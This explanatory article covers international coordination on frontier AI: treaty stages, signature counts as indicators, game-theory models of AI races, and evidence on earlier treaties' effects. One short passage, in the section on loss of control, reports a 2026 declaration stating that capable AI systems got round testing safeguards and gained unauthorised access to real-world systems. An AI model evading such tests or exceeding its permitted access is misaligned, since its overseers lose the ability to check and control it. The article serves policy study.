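# International Coordination on Frontier AI: Treaty Participation and Shared Safety Standards as Indicators of Progress

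## What international coordination on frontier AI means and how progress is judged

International coordination on frontier AI is the attempt by governments, and by the companies they host, to agree on common limits, tests and reporting duties for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. As of December 2026, states have issued declarations at a series of summits, opened a binding convention on AI for signature through the Council of Europe, and begun work on common technical standards. Observers often judge these efforts by counting signatures, which is much easier than establishing whether a rising count means that anyone trains or releases AI more carefully.

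### Who builds frontier AI

A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from drafting text to operating a computer, while a specialised system handles one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers make a general-purpose model. They pass very large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units and adjust the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. They then refine the trained model for use. This process takes large numbers of specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is usually called *compute*. Compute, data and skilled staff bring the cost of developing a leading system from scratch to hundreds of millions of dollars.

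Few countries host companies that can pay this. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private organisations built 91% of them. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar split based on customs records, with an estimated 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is less certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) into China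 through 2025, and its median estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

Chip supply is even more concentrated. At several steps, a single firm has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, and Nvidia in the United States for design. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

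Chinese AI models are close enough behind American ones to worry the United States, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and by at least four months throughout. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' top models, based on Stanford's index. Both findings can be right, since many tests are now too easy to show the difference between a very good model and a better one.

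The United States and China together account for 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025 and nine-tenths of the compute in the largest clusters. A pact between them would cover most of the world's capacity to build frontier AI, leaving very little for a pact among other countries to cover.

### Why states might act together

A government could regulate its own developers and stop there. The case for doing more rests on risks that cross borders.

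Misuse is the clearest reason for international coordination. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The attacker and the victim may live in different countries from the developer. Some developers also release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, so a country's own strict rules give it limited protection against a careless release elsewhere.

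Accidents also cross borders. AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, leave people less time to step in before a fault does damage. The United Nations panel judges that most states depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect.

Loss of control is the most disputed risk. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but incidents reported since then make that judgement look less secure. In September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, stated that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such an intrusion does not meet the definition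 if people can still stop the system, but it is a step towards loss of control.

Competition makes all three worse. Suppose a developer wants three more months to test a model and believes that its nearest rival is seven months behind. It could delay twice and stay ahead, but a third delay would lose it the lead. If the rival accepted the same delay, both could test for longer and neither would lose its place. This is the basic argument for an agreement. Bengio and colleagues write more generally that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

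Governments deciding when to regulate AI face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI risks arrives slowly, so rules adopted too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can also do harm. In the press release with which the United Nations (2026) launched its panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act together "without delay".

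### The instruments, from talks to treaties

States and companies have several ways of coordinating, which differ in how firmly they commit anyone.

In a dialogue, officials meet, compare views and perhaps learn what the other side fears, but they make no commitments. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is an example.

A political declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal obligation. Signatories of the September call, for example, ask for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. No signatory has to do any of this by a given date. At publication, the signatories included leaders from Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but none from the United States or China.

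A company commitment is a developer's promise about its own conduct. It may be as weak in law as a declaration, but it comes from the people who decide whether to train and release a model. Twelve companies published or updated such commitments, known as frontier AI safety frameworks, in 2025. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, and the UN panel notes that no standardised evaluation or outside check backs them.

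A technical standard is a written requirement or test method. It becomes a *shared safety standard* when more than one country or company uses it for AI safety. If two developers follow the same test method, outsiders can compare their results. A standard is usually voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international bodies, that binds its parties in international law. Whether a document is a treaty depends on what the parties intended, which a reader has to look for in the clauses rather than the title. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not mean to bind themselves, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

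### One treaty from negotiation to force

The High Seas Treaty (formal short name "BBNJ Agreement") protects marine life in waters outside any country's jurisdiction. It has recently passed through every stage of the treaty process.

Negotiating the BBNJ Agreement was the first and longest stage. It took nearly two decades, according to *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026), a bulletin from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Ackerson, in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, counts only a little over five years, apparently from the start of the formal conference. The conference adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023. Adoption fixed the wording but did not bind any government.

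The treaty was open for signature for two years from 20 September 2023 and gained 145 signatories. By signing, a state formally endorses the text. Because this treaty also requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet obliged to carry it out, but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat its purpose.

After signing a treaty, a state consents to be bound by ratifying it. The time between the two steps allows its government to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. Palau was the first to ratify the BBNJ Agreement, in January 2024. The sixtieth ratification, which the agreement needed to enter into force, came on 19 September 2025 (IISD, *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*, 2025). On that day the agreement had 145 signatures and 61 ratifications, so more than half of its signatories had not ratified it.

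The High Seas Treaty entered into force, or became binding, 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. It bound only the states that had ratified it, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) announced the hundredth party in September. The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027, and their priority is to settle institutions and operating rules. A hundred states had therefore joined before the parties had met to make decisions or had protected any part of the ocean under the treaty.

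This procedure's length and its ratification threshold both matter for AI. The oceans treaty took about 31 months to go from adoption to entry into force. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly 20-fold to 200-fold in 31 months. The oceans treaty needed ratification by only sixty states, and any sixty would do. An AI treaty with the same rule could enter into force without any member that hosts a frontier developer. Drafters can prevent this by requiring ratification by particular states, but that gives each of them a veto.

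### Participation, depth, adherence and effect

A treaty in force may still change nothing. Four terms help to locate where it fails. *Participation* is which states or companies have joined, and at what stage. *Depth* is how far the agreement requires them to depart from what they would have done without it. *Adherence*, or compliance, is whether they do what it says. *Effect* is the change in behaviour or risk that the agreement itself caused. An invented treaty on testing shows how one can hold and the next fail:

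- Participation without depth: sixty states ratify a duty on developers to publish a safety policy, which all their developers already do.
- Depth without adherence: the treaty instead gives outside testers thirty days with every new model, and a member lets its leading company release after three.
- Adherence without effect on risk: every member enforces the thirty days, and the most dangerous model comes from a company that has moved to a non-member state.

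If an agreement is deep and its members keep it, their behaviour has changed, more or less by definition, but the danger to everyone may be as large as before.

Depth is hard to measure because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. This also makes a good record of adherence ambiguous, since members could be honouring a demanding treaty or one that requires so little that they have no reason to break it. It is also hard for parties to verify each other's adherence, because private firms hold most of the relevant information about frontier AI. The UN panel reports that government experts primarily see the test data that developers choose to share.

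### Why people count signatures anyway

An indicator is an observable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Signatures and standards are attractive indicators because they are public, dated and countable. A depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, records each ratification, and a standards body publishes each standard with a date. The campaign group High Seas Alliance, for example, keeps a running counter in its *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, which it once used to promote a "race for ratification". There is no comparable record of what treaties and standards achieve. The UN panel found dozens of AI governance instruments in use and concluded that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

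Even a simple count of participants depends on who is included. The campaign's tracker gives a different total from the UN's because it omits the European Union's ratification, which does not count towards the sixty, according to a note in AIDA's *Historic High Seas Treaty enters into force*. The September call on frontier AI had 22 names at publication but represented only 20 states, because two signatories were Finland's president and prime minister and another was the President of the European Commission. A state can also ratify with reservations, which exclude certain provisions for that state, and still be counted in the total.

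Counting participants gives every country equal weight, which is a larger problem than the arithmetic. The UN panel repeats an estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That is a fair measure of exclusion, and those countries have a stake in the outcome. Bringing in all 118 would greatly change the indicator but would not by itself change any training run in California or Hangzhou.

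A state's signature is stronger evidence that it will restrain its AI developers when states that won't do so are unlikely to sign. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a given state will restrain its developers, and that nine in ten states that will do so would sign a text. If eight in ten of the other states would sign too, a signature should raise the observer's estimate only to about 53%. If only one in ten of the others would sign, because the text is burdensome or someone checks compliance, the estimate should rise to 90%. Even then, the signature may not have caused the restraint, since the state may have signed because it already planned to hold back. Judging progress by counting signatures and adopted standards therefore requires evidence about which texts and signatories are the ones where signing or adopting goes with caution that would otherwise be absent.

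## Models of why rival states struggle to agree

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Researchers use it to ask when a purely self-interested state would keep a promise to develop AI cautiously. The models are simple and most of their payoffs are invented, so they are a poor guide to what the United States or China will do. They are more useful for working out what conditions an agreement would need in order to last, and whether signing it could create them.

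### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two states choosing whether to develop AI cautiously or race at full speed may face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both are cautious but only 1 if both race, because racing is dangerous. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

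Suppose the payoff from racing against a cautious rival falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because the winner would suffer from any disaster it caused. A state still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to be cautious if its rival is cautious. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters. They catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The game is sometimes also called a trust dilemma.

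| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Race, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state gains by changing course alone. In one, both states are cautious, and in the other, both race. With these numbers, a state should be cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be cautious.

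A declaration could therefore help in a stag hunt merely by making each side more confident that the other will cooperate, but this would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state that fully trusts its rival still gains by racing. Even in a stag hunt, a signature is weaker evidence of a state's intentions than it looks. A state that intends to race also has a reason to sign, because its payoff is 2 if its rival believes the promise and 1 if not.

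### Which game describes AI

Whether rival states can agree depends on how the gain from finishing first compares with the added danger of racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this comparison for two states. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The state that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both states' payoffs fall by c because of the extra risk.

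Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains a state (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever this gain exceeds c. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4 and mutual caution gives each state a payoff of 6. Accelerating against a cautious rival yields 7.4 when c is 1, but only 4.4 when c is 4, which makes the game a stag hunt.

Mutual acceleration stays stable in this model however large the harm, c, becomes, because the model assumes that one reckless state is enough to cause all of it. A state that slows down alone therefore becomes no safer. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. If two racing states are more dangerous than one, the case for slowing down alone is stronger.

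*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. A catastrophe harms everyone by an amount C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

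The formulas give two thresholds for C. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability matter a lot (σ, the uncertainty parameter, is 0.1), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two, they are in a stag hunt. Above the upper threshold, a state should pause even if its rival does not. If losing is less bad, so that the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

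When one state is ahead, the two states become willing to match a pause at different values of C. If the leader would win an even contest 73% of the time, it is willing once C reaches 0.4, but the laggard is not until C reaches 2.8. The leader has less to gain from extra speed because it would probably win anyway.

The result depends on how high governments believe C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This evidence is weak, since a government could sign the declaration whether it put C at 1 or at 9.

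*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the strongest claim that AI is a stag hunt. It starts from two assumptions that usually support racing: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both hold, a race is extremely dangerous even for the state that expects to win. A rival facing permanent defeat might go to war first. A hurried developer might lose control of its system. A winning government could hold enough power to undermine liberal democracy at home. They conclude that because these dangers grow with the power at stake, cooperation serves each state's own interest.

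In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put similar reasoning into a payoff table, where each state gets 5 if both show restraint and a state that races alone gets 3.

One objection to this conclusion is that states value relative power above all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each state a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses alone then loses, and every state cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, which Katzke and Futerman's argument relies on.

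The other objection is that AGI may not give any state a decisive advantage. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or take its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a state could survive losing the race, which weakens both the case for racing and the claim that racing would drive a rival to war. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more here than its actual capabilities.

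No one has measured these beliefs well enough to say which game the United States and China are in. The two countries may be in different games, since they may judge the risk differently.

### Racing without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how dangerous it is for rivals to fail to agree. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At enmity 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

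If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, because skimping on safety is no longer worth it.

Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then see how close its rival is, and it cuts safety to stay ahead when the gap is small. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. The result is not an argument against inspecting AI developers under a treaty, because the model has no treaty in it and teams can respond to a rival's recklessness only by being more reckless themselves.

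*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models whether a state that lags behind a rival will use a dangerous technology before making it safe. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it has caught up. A capable laggard may not wait if the two are bitter enemies.

A state that is behind in AI has little reason to fear an accident if it thinks losing would be just as bad. Suppose, hypothetically, that waiting gives this state a 10% chance of overtaking the leader safely, while deploying now gives it a 40% chance of doing so and a 20% chance of disaster. Let victory be worth 1 and disaster 0. If losing to the leader is worth 0.8, waiting has an expected value of 0.82 and deploying 0.72, so the state waits. If losing is worth 0, the expected values are 0.10 and 0.40, so it deploys.

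The way the leading state treats the one behind therefore affects safety, whatever agreements the two have signed. A government that wants its rival to be careful may need to convince it that coming second would be tolerable.

### Keeping an agreement over time

AI development takes years, and a state that cheats today may suffer for it later, which can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states receive the earlier payoffs every period: 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 5 for cheating on a cautious rival. Each promises restraint until it discovers that the other has cheated, after which both race forever.

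How much a state cares about the future is captured by δ, the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. If discovery takes k periods, a cheat gets 5 for k periods and 1 from then on. Honest restraint pays 3 throughout. Restraint is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

δ must be at least 0.5 if the other side finds out about cheating after one period, and at least 0.84 if it takes four. Raising the prize for cheating from 5 to 9 increases the right-hand side to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, which raises both minimums.

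| Payoff from cheating | Discovery after 1 period | Discovery after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | δ ≥ 0.50 | δ ≥ 0.84 |
| 9 | δ ≥ 0.75 | δ ≥ 0.93 |

An agreement on frontier AI could fail for either reason. Developers can work on a model inside the company for some time before outsiders see it, which lengthens the detection delay k. The prize is also large if AI capability brings military or economic dominance.

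The chance that the race will soon be over also lowers δ. Suppose a state gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.95 but sees a 20% chance that the race will end this year. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With the original prize of 5, the state will keep the agreement if discovery takes two years but not if it takes three. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, cooperation similarly gets harder as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round rises. An agreement that held while AGI seemed distant could break down as it got close, with no change in the agreement's text or membership.

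*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also includes the risk of disaster in its model. The model has two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. AI capability can advance at a speed of at most 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

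The outcome again depends on two thresholds for the risk from racing. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Above (1 − g)α, it is no longer stable for every firm to race, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival is determined to race. Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research would lower both thresholds, because a firm that keeps pace with safety would then give up less growth.

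The model also has a version of k, a lag during which a firm can race in secret before deploying the result. With the same parameters, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 of the model's time units. At a risk of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. States that fear disaster less therefore need to detect cheating much sooner. Information helps here, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a firm that can see its rival break the pace can respond at once, and the rival knows it.

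Even quick detection is not enough if the violator is already too far ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging agreements by how much the first state to break one would raise its chance of winning. By that test, a pact that only verifies behaviour has a weakness, because each side keeps the means to race and can resume suddenly. The other side may find out promptly and still be unable to catch up.

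### Inspections and military secrets

Closer inspection can shorten k, but inspectors may learn things that help an enemy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) identifies this tradeoff as the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers that state's security, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

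The repeated game can show how this prevents an agreement that both sides want. Suppose thorough inspections discover cheating within one period but leak secrets, lowering each state's payoff by 1 in every period that inspections continue. Restraint now pays 2 and cheating pays 4, so δ must be at least (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67. Light inspections leak nothing but take four periods to discover cheating, so δ must be at least about 0.84. A state with a δ of 0.6 would keep neither agreement, although it would keep one whose inspections discovered cheating within one period and leaked nothing.

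Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that agreements to limit AI are especially difficult. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power station and learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft, because the nuclear industry was largely separate from the rest of the armed forces. AI, by contrast, is used throughout civilian and military systems. Inspectors checking limits on a general-purpose model would probably need access to its algorithms, training data and uses, which may reveal both commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

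They propose a narrower agreement instead. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military AI to carry recognisable features, such as special hardware or digital watermarks, so that others could tell it from civilian AI. They admit that states would have reasons to cheat on this agreement too, and that it could work only if any secret advantage were short-lived and small. These are the same two conditions that k and the prize represent in the repeated game.

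The size of the dead zone depends on what inspectors need to see. A treaty on how many chips a state uses for training may need less access than one on what a model can do, and some proposed detection methods aim to reveal chip use without revealing the model's capabilities. It is therefore too strong to say that inspection is impossible as a general rule, but inspection is the right difficulty to focus on. This difficulty also means that the treaties states find easiest to sign may provide the least evidence of compliance.

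*Enemies in Agreement* (New Books Network, 2026), a summary of Vaynman's book on arms control, reports her finding that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement between adversaries possible.

### Bargaining over the terms

In the models so far, states already agree on what "restraint" means. In practice, they would first have to agree on which AI models to limit, how to count chips and who inspects, and each option would favor one side.

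In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models cooperation in two stages. States first bargain over the terms of a deal, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they must keep to those terms. Earlier theorists had stressed that states which care about the future find it easier to cooperate. Fearon points out that such states also have more reason to hold out for better terms if the deal is going to last.

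Suppose two drafts of an AI agreement each pay 3.5 per period to the state they favour and 2.5 to the other, and both states get 1 per period until they agree. A state can accept the worse draft now, or wait one period in the hope that its rival gives in. With a discount factor δ of 0.7, waiting is worthwhile only if the state sees at least a 64% chance of its rival giving in. With a δ of 0.95, an 8% chance is enough. Both states may keep waiting for many periods, and they continue to race in the meantime.

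Long negotiations may mean that the parties do not care about an agreement, or that they expect to be bound by it and are bargaining over details that will matter. When hundreds of officials approve a text in a few days, there is some reason to doubt that their states expect to follow it, since states rarely bargain hard over terms they do not plan to keep.

A leading state and a lagging one may reach a deal by trading different things. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact enforces itself because each side loses something if it ends. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too narrow nor too wide. Export controls and smuggling both affect that gap, so they may also affect whether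 such a deal is possible.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think rival states can restrain each other with threats, without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. This threat is meant to deter any state from making the bid. They argue that states are already close to this position because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

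The idea is persuasive because a state that believes it is about to lose everything has reason to act even without a treaty. In the repeated game, sabotage makes the punishment for cheating worse. If a state that cheats gets −1 per period after discovery instead of 1, restraint holds when δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 + 1), or about 0.33. When cheating is discovered after one period, a δ of about 0.33 is therefore enough to deter it, compared with 0.5 under the threat of mutual racing.

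But the delay before discovery still enters as an exponent, so if discovery takes four periods, δ must be about 0.76. Deterrence by sabotage requires much of the same knowledge of a rival's progress as a treaty does, but states have to get it by spying rather than with the rival's consent.

Mueller's essay on preventing attacks on AI projects, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, raises further problems. Crippling the large and varied American AI industry by physical force would take more than a few small strikes, and an attack large enough to do it would risk war between nuclear powers. Small or deniable attacks are safer for the attacker but may do too little damage to stop a determined project. An attacker that expects to stay hidden is also hard to deter by threatening retaliation. China might not want to attack at all if it thinks it can copy American advances and put them to better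 use.

However, Mueller also argues that a state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for equal damage to the leader's. That willingness would make its threat more believable.

States could use both deterrence and treaties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence could give states time to solve the technical problems, and that they would use this time better if they cooperated. There is some tension between the two approaches, though, because opening data centres to inspectors helps a rival identify targets, and dispersing or hiding them for protection makes an agreement harder to verify.

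Another approach is to reduce the harm from losing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of progress. If this raised a cautious state's payoff against a racing rival from 0 to 0.5 in the stag hunt, the state would need to be only 33% confident that its rival would be cautious, down from 50%. It would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

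### Why few states join a demanding treaty

Most treaties have many potential members, and nobody can force them to join. The economist Scott Barrett, who studied environmental agreements, asked how many states would join such a treaty. Each state can leave if it does better outside, so the treaty has to be "self-enforcing".

In a model with ten equal states, each state that restrains itself gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 but gives up 2.5. A state acting alone would lose 1.5 overall, so none does. If two states formed an agreement, each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which is still not worthwhile. With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop restraining themselves and the leaver gets nothing, so all three stay. But a fourth state already gets a benefit of 3 from outside the agreement, and joining would give it only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5,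 so it stays out, as do the other six.

If all ten states joined, each would get 7.5, which is more than the 0.5 each of the three members gets or the 3 each outsider gets. The treaty still stops at three members because an outsider that joined alone would get 1.5 instead of 3, and it cannot bring the others in with it.

Changing the cost of restraint shows that a treaty with more members can achieve less. If restraint costs each state 9.5, a treaty is worthwhile only if all ten join. All ten stay because the treaty would collapse if any one left, but each gains only 0.5, for a total of 5, compared with 22.5 under the three-member treaty. If restraint costs 0.9, less than its benefit to the state itself, all ten would hold back even without a treaty, so signing one would change nothing.

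Frontier AI differs from this case because two states hold most of the capacity. Suppose that each state's restraint provides 4.5 of the ten units of benefit, and that each gives up 6 units by restraining itself. A state that does so alone loses 1.5 units, but if both do, each gains 3. If one left the treaty, the other would stop restraining itself too, so neither wants to leave. A treaty between the two would secure nine-tenths of the available benefit, so it would matter little if the other states stayed out.

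That reduces free riding but makes the treaty more fragile, because no group of other states can make up for the loss of either leading power. Barrett's basic model also assumes that members notice a departure at once and can respond without lasting harm, whereas an AI rival that leaves in secret may gain a lead that the other never closes. An outsider in his model benefits from the members' efforts, but in an arms race it may also use their restraint to overtake them.

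Smaller states could undermine a treaty between two powers by hosting a developer that wants to avoid its rules. The few that control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines could also support the treaty by refusing to supply a state that cheats.

### Simulation games

Simulation games include some of what equations leave out, namely confusion, personal trust and unplanned events. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams of players act as governments and AI companies, and choose policies and research projects as AI becomes more capable. Facilitators decide the outcomes.

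Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience to review 43 of these games, played over four years, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between the teams were destabilising, and cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

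The 43 games are much weaker evidence of how states behave than 43 observations of real states would be. The designers decided how dangerous AI would be and how much cooperation would help, so a bad end to a race partly reflects their assumptions. Players also know they are in an exercise about AI risk, and they do not answer to voters, generals or shareholders. The games are more useful for identifying possibilities that a two-by-two table leaves out, such as a company resisting its own government or a theft that wipes out a lead overnight. Estimating how often such events would happen in reality requires historical evidence.

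## What studies of earlier treaties show

States have made more than 250,000 treaties, but it is hard to tell whether joining one changes what a state does, because nobody can see what the members would have done otherwise. Researchers have tried to get around this by pooling many statistical studies, comparing members with similar non-members, and following single treaties for decades. Their results give little support to counting members as a measure of progress. Membership seems to mean most where a state gives something up to join or loses something by staying out.

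### The broadest review of treaty effects

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a review, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Steven Hoffman, who led it, writes for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years his team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

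The team sorted the treaties into six fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction in the other five fields, and a few treaties seemed to do harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the evidence linked to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since little happens to them if they ignore the terms.

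It is less clear why trade and finance treaties did better. Poirier says they worked with or without enforcement clauses, so the clauses do not explain it. One possible reason is that members of a trade agreement can retaliate without such a clause by closing their own markets. Another is that companies that profit from the agreement will lobby to keep it. *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, a law review article, argues that fierce political fights over the framework behind the World Trade Organization (WTO) left behind interest groups willing to defend it. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court met hardly any opposition at first and later proved fragile. If this is right, a lack of company opposition to an AI treaty should worry its supporters.

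Outside trade and finance, enforcement, which includes financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This is discouraging for AI, because shared incident reporting, one of the main requests in the September 2026 call on frontier AI, is a transparency measure.

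Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to have more effect, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman think large forums may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. They also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. They take this as a sign that the attention and contact surrounding negotiations change behaviour more than the legal duty does. But the same pattern would appear if governments changed their policies for other reasons and then signed treaties that matched.

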